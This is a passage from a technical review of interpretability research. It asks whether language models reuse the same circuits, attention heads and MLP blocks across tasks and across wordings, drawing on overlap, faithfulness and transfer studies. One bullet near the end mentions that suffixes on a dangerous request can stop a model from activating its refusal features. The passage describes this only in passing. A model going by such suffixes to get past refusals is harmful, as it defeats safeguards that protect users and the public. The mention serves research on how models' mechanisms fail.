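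That is close to the 12% and 13% overlap, counting only heads, between Merullo and colleagues' colour circuit and the circuits for Greater-Than and World Capitals. It is far below their 78% overlap between the name and colour tasks. The 78% also counted only heads, so MLP blocks that every task needs cannot have produced it. Merullo and colleagues' experiment with redirected inhibition heads also gave evidence of a shared mechanism, without counting shared components. Li and Subramani's objection therefore applies mainly to circuits that include MLP blocks, although a few heads may also be necessary for every task.

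The results also depend on the attribution method, which changed the circuits more than the task did. This is partly because EAP-IG selects so many MLP blocks, especially in the Gemma models. By contrast, heads make up 38% to 81% of a RelP circuit in those models. A figure from one method may therefore reflect the kinds of component that method tends to select, as well as what the tasks have in common.

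### Little overlap among ten language tasks

A study with more tasks and larger models seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their question came from neuroscience, where many researchers believe that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions for reasoning or mathematics.

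Five of the tasks were formal, meaning they mostly tested whether a model gets the form of language right, for example by matching a verb to its subject or giving the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The other five were functional, meaning the model had to use language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. These were the name task, Colored Objects, Greater-Than, naming capitals, and tracking which box contains which object. If models had a separate language network, the circuits for formal tasks should share many parts with each other and few with the circuits for functional tasks.

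For each task, Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the smallest set of connections that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. These circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections on average.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap of connections | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

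The formal circuits overlapped little even with each other, so there is no sign of a single language network in the overlap figures. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and the reverse task. The name, colour and box-tracking tasks also had relatively high overlap, averaging 0.27. This extends Merullo and colleagues' finding about the name and colour tasks to larger models and to box tracking.

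Cross-task faithfulness separated the two groups better. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster, whether the circuits consisted of connections, components or neurons. In the version published the following year, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) conclude that formal tasks probably share a set of mechanisms, although a given task may not need all of them. But a median of 0.11 means that one formal circuit typically restores only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, so whatever the tasks share is usually far from enough to perform them.

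The functional tasks all used English sentences, which could have made their circuits overlap with the formal ones. Hanna and colleagues therefore added arithmetic in symbols and repeating the last of four random tokens, two tasks without any natural language. Their circuits still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones, so the overlap does not depend on English wording. The arithmetic circuit did not have an especially high overlap with the Greater-Than circuit, although both tasks involve numbers.

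### Shared components, different connections

The two studies agree about MLP blocks, despite their different overlap figures. Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in every circuit, and most of the connections common to all circuits were between MLP blocks. They call this a backbone through all the layers. Leaving it out of the comparison lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Two tasks can use the same block but share few of its connections. In Gemma 2 2B, the MLP block in the thirteenth layer has 117 possible inputs: 104 heads, 12 earlier MLP blocks and the original token vector. If two circuits each used ten of these inputs, chosen independently, they would share about one on average. The block would count as fully shared in a comparison of components, but the Jaccard index for its incoming connections would be only about 4%.

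This explains part of the difference between the studies, but Hanna and colleagues also compared components and still found low overlap for most pairs of tasks. Their component circuits contained about a quarter of the model's components on average. In Llama-3 8B, that would be about 264 of 1,056 components, of which at most 32 could be MLP blocks. Even if two circuits of that size both contained all 32, these blocks would add only about six percentage points to the Jaccard index. Li and Subramani's circuits were smaller, and MLP blocks made up between a quarter and a half of them in Llama-3.2-3B and almost all of them in the Gemma models. Shared MLP blocks therefore had a much greater effect on their overlap figures.

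The two studies also scored components differently. Li and Subramani used the log-probability of the right answer, which can also rise when a component makes all other tokens less likely. Hanna and colleagues used the difference between right and wrong answers, which gives less weight to such general effects.

### Could reuse be what lets models generalise?

Li and Subramani point out that low specificity counts against a circuit only if tasks ought to have separate circuits. Training may favour operations that support many behaviours, and these operations may be what lets a model handle unfamiliar problems. Their example is in-context learning, which probably works because the model can apply the same retrieval operations to new material. On this view, the parts that all circuits share are worth studying in their own right.

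Their experiments do not test this idea. They leave to later work whether high reuse on one task could predict how well a model generalises to related tasks. Researchers would also need to show that the shared parts perform the same operation in different tasks.

Li and Subramani compared copies of OLMo-2-1B saved during training, measuring how consistently each circuit used the same components across prompts for one task. Consistency was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then fell for most of the training run, which covered about 4 trillion. In the final stage, accuracy on CopyColors rose from 38% to 98% and its circuit became more consistent, but the name circuit became less consistent. These results concern reuse across prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about reuse across tasks, but they give no reason to assume that a model reuses more of its components as it becomes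 more capable.

### Editing a model through one component

Some editing methods alter a stored fact by changing a weight matrix, which may disturb other tasks that use the same matrix. Li and Subramani cite Hase and colleagues, who found that locating a fact does not straightforwardly show where to edit it. They also cite Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, who found that edits can have low specificity.

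Neither Li and Subramani nor Hanna and colleagues edited a model, so their results can only suggest where side effects might occur. Removing dozens of components is much more drastic than changing how one block responds to the name of a city. Even if every task needs a block, a small, targeted change to it can leave those tasks intact. But both studies suggest that an MLP block's presence in a task's circuit is a poor reason to choose it for an edit. In Hanna and colleagues' models, every MLP block was in every task's circuit.

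Editing neurons should be more selective, but it can miss much of the target behaviour. Editing the neurons that recur across name prompts might change almost nothing, since the models could do the task without them. Editing the neurons that matter on one prompt might work for that prompt and fail on another. The losses of 26% to 31% in Gemma 2 2B also suggest that changing many neurons at once can still affect unrelated tasks.

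The low overlap between connections suggests another approach, which is to change only what one component passes to another. This is difficult by editing weights, because most connections have no weights of their own. A researcher could instead intervene while the model is running, or change only the directions that a particular later component reads. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods that change directions in the model's activations rather than whole components.

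Researchers should test any edit on both related and unrelated tasks. For example, after changing how a model matches verbs to subjects, they could test it on plurals of invented words, because formal circuits work slightly better on each other's tasks. They could also test it on arithmetic, which depends on the same MLP blocks as verb agreement. Making a random change of the same size to the same block would show how much of the damage comes from simply disturbing the block.

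## Does a shared head do the same job in each task?

Removing a head can show that two tasks depend on it, but not what it contributes to either one. The head may respond to different things in the two tasks and write different outputs, as lexical task heads do, or later components may use the same output differently. A head's importance also depends on what the rest of the model does, as Kadem and Zheng point out.

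### One head, several behaviours

A head can do two jobs within one prompt. In 2023, researchers traced how a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks completes Python documentation. The prompt contains a function's list of arguments, then documentation that describes them one at a time, and the model has to name the next argument. If the function lists "size, files" and the documentation has just described "size", the answer is "files".

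Head 1.4 contributes to this twice. It attends from the comma after "size" in the function's argument list to "size", like a previous-token head. In the documentation, where "param" comes before each argument, it attends from the last "param" to the "size" that followed the previous "param", like an induction head. Later heads use both pieces of information to find "files" and copy it.

To find out what triggers each behaviour, the researchers put three random words between two copies of the same token. When that token was "param", the head attended from the second copy to the first of the three words, as an induction head should. When it was a comma, the head attended to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most other tokens, such as "lemon", it attended only to the marker at the start of the text, so it was probably idle. Putting an equals sign just before the comma made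 the head act like an induction head again, so the wider context also matters.

The researchers then classified about 5 million of the head's attention patterns on web text and code. The head most often attended to previous tokens, but many patterns fitted none of their categories. One frequent pattern was attention from an indented new line to an earlier line with a larger indentation. The researchers tested three behaviours on short pieces of code. At the position where each behaviour occurs, they made the head attend only to the start marker.

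| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Right top prediction, intact model | Right top prediction, head redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Finding a larger indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to previous tokens | 100% | 80% |

All three behaviours therefore affect the model's predictions. If one task required induction and another required correct indentation, the circuits for both tasks would contain head 1.4, so it would count as reused in a measure of their overlap.

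Larger models have such heads too. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier research had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it attends from one line break to the previous one, as expected. But it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of these behaviours, so they are less likely to be a single behaviour.

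These behaviours need not interfere with one another, because a head can write in many directions and use different ones for different jobs. A later component can then respond to one job and ignore the others. A neuron, by contrast, writes along a single direction, so later components need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

The kind of head that tasks share also varies between models. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) divides reasoning into sub-tasks, such as matching a rule's condition and selecting a premise, and finds many heads that serve several of them. These shared heads mostly read information from the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while in Qwen models they are involved in making the decision.

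### The same facts under two instructions

Changing the task usually changes the text as well, so a head may behave differently only because it is processing different words. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the facts in the prompt the same and changed only the question. Each prompt states whether each of the connections A→B, B→C and A→C is present. One question asks whether A→B and B→C are both present, forming a path from A to C. The other asks whether the direct connection A→C is present. They compared the tasks on facts for which the two questions have opposite answers.

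They studied five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each, they chose three heads at increasing depths and one site in the residual stream of a later layer. They then took two measurements at the last token of the prompt:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}, \qquad P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

To measure the *influence* $I_{ij}$ of head $i$ on a later site $j$, the researchers shifted the head's output up and down by $\delta = 2$ standard deviations, along a direction that separates the two tasks, and recorded the resulting positions $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ at the later site. They measured the *importance* $P_i$ of site $i$ as the drop in the logit difference $m$ between the right and wrong answers when they replaced the site's activation with an average.

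The same components influenced each other by different amounts when the question changed. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third rose from 0.011 in the path task to 0.024 in the direct task, while its influence on the residual stream site fell from 0.045 to 0.035. The first head's influence on the second went from −0.015 to almost zero.

To compare the two measures, Mohapatra and Bassett treated each task's six influence values as one vector and its four importance values as another. For each measure, a larger angle between a model's vectors for the two tasks means that the pattern changes more. The angle was larger for influence than for importance in all four models tested, by 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B and 12 in Qwen3-14B. But this comparison depends heavily on the residual stream site.

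| Model | Extra rotation of influence, all sites | Influence rotation, heads only | Importance rotation, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.8° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

The residual stream site contains the combined output of all earlier layers, so replacing it does far more damage than replacing one head. It accounts for 97.8% to 99.95% of the squared length of the importance vectors, so they can hardly rotate even if the heads' importance changes. The angle also doesn't measure changes in overall size. In Gemma, replacing this site caused a drop of 8.0 logits in the path task and 3.3 in the direct task, but the importance pattern rotated by only about 4 degrees. With the three heads alone, the difference between the two rotations was not statistically significant in any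 model. The results show that influence can change with the task, but they are weak evidence that the roles of heads change more than their importance does.

### Switching the task from inside the model

In a second experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett numbered the facts and asked Gemma and Qwen either whether the connection in fact 1 was present or whether the connection in fact 2 was. They calculated the average difference in the residual stream between the two questions, using prompts where both questions had the same answer. They then added this difference before layer 12 in prompts that asked about fact 1, so even the written question stayed the same.

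Both models switched to fact 2. Across both directions of the edit, they gave the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and kept the right answer on all 512 where the answers matched. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

The heads also responded to different facts in different tasks. To measure this, the researchers changed one fact at a time from absent to present and calculated the average squared change in a head's output. The table shows the results for the third head in each model.

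| Third head's response to | Gemma, before edit | Gemma, after edit | Qwen, before edit | Qwen, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 16.4 | 0.1 | 63.4 | 2.1 |
| Fact 2 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 1.6 | 66.3 |

The same head therefore responds to different facts in different tasks, but it could still be doing the same job. After the edit, fact 2 determines the answer, so a head that carries "true" or "false" towards the output would start responding to fact 2 without any change in its function. This explanation is more plausible because the researchers began with heads whose activations differed most between true and false answers. The switch was also widespread among heads in the late layers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a shift to the other fact, their median score was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

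Neither of the later two heads controlled the switch, either. When the researchers restored one head's original output and left the edit in place, they undid less than 2% of the change in the answer's logit difference.

The strongest evidence that a head's role can change comes from what happens downstream. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how a change in the second head's output affects the third head's output, once with the edit and once without it. If $a_k$ is the change that they produced in the second head along direction $k$, and $b_k$ the resulting change in the third, the estimated response map is

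$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{b_k a_k^{\top}}{\lVert a_k\rVert^2}$$

They then replaced the second head's output with what it would have been if one fact were different, and used the maps to predict the third head's response. If the connection worked the same way in both tasks, an average of the two maps should predict the response about as well as the map for the current task. The task-specific map reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen.

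The Qwen maps were also poor predictors overall. Even the task-specific map's error was about 81% of the error from predicting no response at all, compared with 18% in Gemma. The researchers tested each map on the same prompt they used to estimate it, so the result doesn't show that a map for one task would work on new prompts.

In a final experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett kept the change to the second head fixed. They fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on similar tasks, then asked the models whether two connections were both present. One was absent, and the researchers added the change that its presence would cause in the second head. This connection could make the answer "true" only if the other was already present. The third head's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen when the other connection was present as when it was absent. The same output can therefore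 have a different effect, although in Gemma the result held for only one of the two connections after comparison with random changes.

### When the correct computation is known

In an ordinary language model, researchers do not know in advance what the heads should compute. A head that is hard to interpret may have several jobs, or it may do part of a job that takes a group of heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) studies transformers trained on artificial sequences for which theory specifies the correct computation.

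Several independent hidden processes, called factors, generate each sequence. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a separate estimate of each factor's state. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that models store these estimates in separate subspaces of the residual stream. The subspaces overlap at first but become orthogonal during training, so the model can update one estimate without disturbing the others.

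It would be natural for each factor to have its own heads as well, but the ICML paper finds that this need not happen. The reason is that a transformer adds up the outputs of its heads. If $P_f$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace of factor $f$, the attention layer's update to that factor at position $i$ is

$$u_f(i) = P_f \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h} x_j$$

Here $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention of head $h$ from position $i$ to position $j$, and $W^h$ combines its value and output matrices. Correct predictions depend only on the heads' total contribution. If a factor needs a contribution of 0.6 from some token, one head can supply all of it, or two heads can supply 0.4 and 0.2. Either head can also contribute to a different factor.

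In the trained models, some heads specialised in one factor, some shared one with other heads, and others contributed to several. The pattern depended on the process that generated the data, the number of heads and the course of training. The paper therefore introduces *effective subspace attention*, which combines where all the heads attend with what they write into a given subspace. It recovered the computation that theory predicts even when the attention patterns of individual heads made no sense.

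Two computations that are independent by design can thus share heads. We cannot tell from the artificial sequences how often this happens in language models, but in those models one job can also be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes previous-token behaviour that several heads perform together, each reading from a largely separate part of the residual stream. Even the main head, head 1 in layer 1, puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

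### Dependence on context is not the same as several jobs

Another approach is to measure how much a head's output depends on its context. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predict a head's output from the tokens in a text, ignoring their order. The prediction uses the head's average behaviour in a large collection of texts. The actual output $z$ then differs from the prediction $\hat z$ for two reasons:

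$$z - \hat z = \sum_t (A_t - \hat A_t)\,\bar v_t + \sum_t \hat A_t\,(\bar v_t - \mu_t)$$

For each token type $t$, $A_t$ is the head's actual attention, $\hat A_t$ is its predicted attention, $\bar v_t$ is the value it reads in this text, and $\mu_t$ is the average value across texts. The first sum is large when the head attends to unexpected tokens. The second is large when those tokens carry unusual information, perhaps because earlier heads have added something to them.

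Adler and colleagues score the deviation on a scale from 0, when the two outputs point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. In GPT-2 Small, the average score across all heads was 0.46 on prompts that required induction, 0.37 on few-shot tasks and 0.29 on ordinary text. They also ranked the heads by how far their average output for each token type differed from the prediction. The top 20 included three of the four induction heads in Wang and colleagues' name circuit and five of its 11 mover and backup heads.

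A high deviation from average behaviour doesn't mean that a head has several jobs. An induction head can follow one rule in every text, but its output is hard to predict from an average because the rule selects different tokens each time. A previous-token head also depends on word order, but it ranks low because its deviations cancel out over many texts.

Whether a head helps with a task is also a limited guide to its function. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) classifies heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant according to their effect on a task, but a head can change class between tasks without changing its function. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium, for example, help with names but are slightly unhelpful in the Colored Objects task.

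### One general rule with different inputs

Some heads that seem to change roles between tasks may be applying a single rule to different inputs. Luger and colleagues found a possible example in another Claude 3.5 Haiku head, which earlier work had identified as selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated the head most strongly contained such questions. The head was also active when the model was about to state the sentiment of a text or continue a dialogue between two speakers.

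In every example examined, the head copied information from the token it attended to, but the features it matched to select that token differed between multiple-choice questions and sentiment tasks. The head could therefore have many jobs that all involve copying. However, its key weights map the feature for "correct answer" close to other features that mark relevant content, even though these features are nearly unrelated in the residual stream. This suggests that the head responds to them in the same way. In the head that measures line width, by contrast, the features closest to a year were all about years.

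Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head probably has one job, but they are not fully convinced, because they examined only a few examples and have no description of that job precise enough to check against the rest. The description "copies whatever is relevant" can fit almost any example if researchers decide what was relevant after seeing where the head attended.

A precise rule can also cover only part of what a head does. Another head in the same model seems to attend from a country to places that don't belong to it. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in one country when one was actually foreign. The head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others 98% of the time. On ordinary text, however, some examples involved no places, and others involved places that all belonged to the same region.

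Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, express such rules as programs that researchers can test. They gave a language model examples of a head's attention and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. For each head, they then chose the best program from all those written for heads in the same model. The overlap between predicted and actual attention averaged 69% in GPT-2 Small and 79% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

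Programs can also replace the attention patterns of real heads. When programs of the wrong type replaced the patterns of the first 5% to 10% of heads, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 1,000%. The best-fitting programs did far less damage, so the differences between rules matter. However, the researchers started with the best-matched heads, many of which may have been doing almost nothing. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, the best program was one written for a different head. A good fit therefore shows that a rule describes a head's attention, but not that the rule is specific to that head. The programs also predict only where a head attends, while the model's own matrices still determine what it writes.

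### Which descriptions can fail?

Whether a head does the same job in two tasks depends on how specifically one describes the job. Every head moves information from tokens whose keys match its query, so under that description any shared head does the same job by definition. If one instead defines the job by the head's exact activations, no head does the same job in two tasks, or even in two different prompts. Experiments can contradict descriptions that fall between these extremes.

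| Description of a mover head | Prediction for a new task | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| It moves information from tokens that match its query | None | None, because every head does this |
| It copies the token it attends to | The head raises that token's logit | The head attends to "France" and raises "Paris" |
| It copies the candidate that the inhibition heads do not point to | Redirecting the inhibition heads changes where it attends | Its attention stays the same |
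| It copies the name of the person who receives something | The head is idle when nobody receives anything | The head copies colours |

The second description is testable but leaves out how the head selects a token. The third also covers the selection and one connection to other heads, so if it holds in both tasks, that is much better evidence of a shared mechanism. The fourth is easy to test, but Merullo and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Medium contradict it.

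Researchers should settle on a description of what the head does before they look at the second task. For example, they could use only prompts about names to write a program that imitates the head, including a rule for its output, and then replace the head with that program in a task about colours. If the head does the same job in both tasks, the program should preserve performance about as well as one written for colours, and much better than ablating the head does. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether later components use the head's output in the same way.

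## Does reuse follow the structure of a task or its surface wording?

Two tasks that share a circuit usually have similar prompts and similar computations. The name and colour tasks both require the model to choose from a list, but their prompts also both repeat a word from that list, so the shared heads could be responding to either similarity. Two experiments can separate these possibilities. If the wording changes but the computation stays the same, a shared mechanism should stay in use, while a heuristic triggered by surface wording should drop out or respond in the wrong place. If the computation changes but the wording stays the same, the heuristic should stay in use, and a different mechanism should replace the shared one.

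Neither experiment is likely to give an all-or-nothing result, because components that respond to particular words will differ when the wording changes, and components that every task needs will be reused even when the computation changes.

### Prompts that should defeat the name circuit

Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 Small does worse on the name task when an extra sentence repeats the right name. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined what the name circuit does on such prompts. If the circuit discards any name that occurs twice, it should fail when "Mary was happy" comes just before John gives the drink, because both names then occur twice. In a harder version, the extra sentence "Mary sat on a bench" makes "Mary" occur three times, so a model that suppressed the most repeated name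 would answer "John".

The researchers generated 200 prompts of each type and measured the average logit difference in favour of the right name.

| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit alone | New circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

GPT-2 Small still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but by a smaller margin each time. A logit difference of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John", compared with about 33 times on the original prompts. Surprisingly, the original circuit did better than the whole model on the prompts that should have made it fail, with a faithfulness of 259% on the hardest ones.

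The way the circuit is tested explains this result. Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies token positions as well as heads. It includes a path from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads, but none from a second "Mary", because the original prompts never contained one. To test the circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average values, which removes the information that "Mary" also occurs twice. The circuit can then detect only the repeated "John", so the inhibition heads reliably steer the mover heads away from the wrong name. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the usual label for the second mention of the subject.

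Comparing where heads attend in the isolated circuit and in the intact model confirmed the explanation. Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the intact model, but gives "John" more than twice as much as "Mary" in the isolated circuit. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 also shift toward "John" in the circuit. Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend much more to "John" than to "Mary" even in the intact model, which helps explain why the model usually gets these prompts right.

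The same artefact could affect any test that runs a circuit on new prompts. A high score may mean the circuit generalises, or that the ablation has removed whatever made the new prompts difficult. Comparing the circuit with the whole model, as Nainani and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two.

The researchers repeated the path patching on the new prompts to find out how the model itself handles them. The same mover and inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new mover heads appeared. The new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original. The original circuit has 110 edges. The circuit for prompts with two mentions of "Mary" adds 10 edges and the circuit for three mentions adds 20, so the original makes up 92% and 85% of them. The extra edges run from the additional mentions of "Mary" through the same duplicate-token and previous-token heads that process "John". These percentages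 depend partly on the search, which started with the original circuit and added paths to it, so the path patching results are more independent evidence of reuse. The new circuits reproduce only 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference, so they are probably incomplete.

The extra edges make the circuit worse at the task but more like the model, because they cause the inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" as well. The heads therefore stay in use when the wording changes, but they respond to repetition even where it is misleading. A simple heuristic of suppressing repeated names would do the same, since the new prompts repeat a second name and still repeat the first. A prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store, and he gave a drink to" repeats neither name. If the same heads still steered the model towards "Mary", they would have to be tracking who gives the drink and not just which name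 occurs twice.

How the model chooses between two repeated names is unclear. The model does better when "Mary" comes before "John" in the opening clause. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous-token head 2.2 determines the choice, because it attends mostly to whichever name comes first. But by their own explanation, more attention to "Mary" at this stage should lead the inhibition heads to suppress her name, which would make the model do worse with this order.

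### One circuit for each wording?

Reuse across wordings is less complete in other tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares 32 variants of four tasks. The variants differ in sentence structure, complexity or the kind of words they contain. The researchers found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and ran it on the prompts of related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than sampling noise could explain.

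| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Naming the object in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Continuing a repeated sequence, which needs little more than induction, passed every time. In the box task, reuse depended even on the box's position in the list. The circuit that Qwen2.5-7B uses for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box. Transfer weakened gradually with the distance between positions, so the model seems to use partly separate circuits for different places in the list.

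*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a sharper division between sentence templates. The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 Small matches a verb to its subject. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, though circuits within each group shared many. The researchers conclude that the model has redundant algorithms for one task and that nobody can list them all, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. In one case, patching a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones instead.

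A search over many wordings at once can hide this kind of division, because the circuit it returns may be several narrow circuits combined. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* shows this with an equal mixture of additions and box questions in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit for additions alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone had 0.12 on additions, so neither could do the other's task. The search on the mixture returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on boxes, and 98% of its edges were in at least one of the separate circuits.

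Circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the prompt tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but edges found for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, so the tests were not simply insensitive.

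This result weakens the case for redundant algorithms in GPT-2 Small, because that case rests mainly on circuit overlap. It does not refute the other results, since changing token frequency is a much milder change than changing sentence structure. The transfer failures are better evidence than overlap, especially the seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts.

How much the wording changes also matters. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that rewording an instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data did. Renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared 500-edge circuits for one name prompt, its paraphrases and the name task as a whole, and found that they all shared 66 edges. Most of these findings are consistent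 with circuits that share a small core and differ elsewhere.

### Calculating an expression or only spelling it out

Kisako and colleagues varied the wording and the computation separately, using the same set of arithmetic expressions. In two of their tasks, the model calculates an expression such as "2 * 12 + 3", written in digits or in words. In two others, it only converts the expression from digits to words or from words to digits. The table shows cross-task faithfulness in Qwen3-8B when each circuit contains the top 2.5% of edges.

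| Circuit found for | Calculating, digits | Calculating, words | Digits to words | Words to digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating, digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Calculating, words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Digits to words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Words to digits | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Circuits transferred better across notations than across computations. The circuit found for calculating in words did as well on digits as the circuit found for digits. The two conversion circuits were also nearly interchangeable, even though each task's input is the other's output. But the calculation circuits scored only 0.40 to 0.59 on conversion, while the conversion circuits scored 0.94 or more.

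The separation is weaker in the other direction. The circuit for converting digits to words scored 0.48 on calculating in digits, which is 80% of the calculation circuit's own score of 0.60. But 0.60 is itself low. The corrupted prompts have different answers from the originals, so a score near 0.5 can mean that the model prefers neither answer. The comparison provides little evidence about how the model calculates until the calculation circuit is large enough to calculate reliably.

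Using the smallest sufficient circuit for each task weakened this transfer and made the groups of tasks more distinct, although some of the finer groupings changed. Edge overlap was highest between the two calculation tasks and between the two conversion tasks, which supports the same grouping as faithfulness, but less clearly.

The other tasks mostly fit this pattern. In Qwen3-8B, the calculation circuits scored between −0.01 and 0.07 on matching verbs to subjects, choosing "he" or "she", and naming a word's category. The circuit for sums written in English words also scored in this range, so writing the sums in words did not lead the model to reuse the circuits for these language tasks. The broad separation between arithmetic and language appeared in all five models, although the tasks grouped somewhat differently in Llama-3.1-8B.

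Two parsing tasks tested whether a more abstract similarity would also lead to reuse. In one, the model must identify the part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it must find the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence, which is "students" in "many students study" and "study" in "students often study". Both require the model to work out which elements belong together. However, in Qwen3-8B the circuit for formulas scored 0.57 on formulas but 0.14 on sentences, and the circuit for sentences scored 0.69 on sentences but 0.18 on formulas.

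One explanation Kisako and colleagues offer is that the models calculate an expression without parsing it first, by combining several terms at once or relying on heuristics. The calculation circuit's score of only 0.36 on parsing formulas is consistent with this. But the two parsing tasks may have less in common than their description suggests. Parsing formulas depends on knowing that multiplication comes before addition, while the other task depends on distinguishing adjectives from adverbs. A model could learn each without a general parsing procedure, and could still have one for longer sentences.

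### When a general mechanism goes unused

Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model that solves a problem in one wording but fails in another may still contain a general mechanism, which did not determine the failed answer. The failure therefore does not reliably show that the model had learned only a rule for the first wording, as the heuristics reading holds. In their view, a general circuit justifies trust in an output only if the prompt activates it, other components apply it correctly to the case, and its result outweighs competing signals.

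They give examples of how each of these conditions can fail:

- **The mechanism stays inactive.** Certain suffixes on a dangerous request can prevent a model from activating the features that normally lead it to refuse.
- **The model applies it wrongly.** A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes made impossible turns after forced detours, and the researchers who trained it concluded that it had no accurate map. Queloz, Beckmann and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its activations. They traced the errors to a weak signal for the taxi's current position.
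- **Other components outweigh it.** Some models fail to balance brackets because unreliable components drown out reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

Success on a task can also be misleading, because a model may rely on surface wording. A version of GPT-2 trained to classify film reviews did well partly by using actors' names that were associated with positive or negative reviews in the data. Replacing a name often reversed the model's classification.

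Their argument also means that a different circuit for each wording is not in itself evidence of heuristics. If a known circuit is inactive on a reworded prompt, the model may be using another that works just as well. Queloz and Beckmann cite a series of twenty searches in GPT-2 that penalised the reuse of connections and still found several circuits that were each sufficient for the same task but had little in common.

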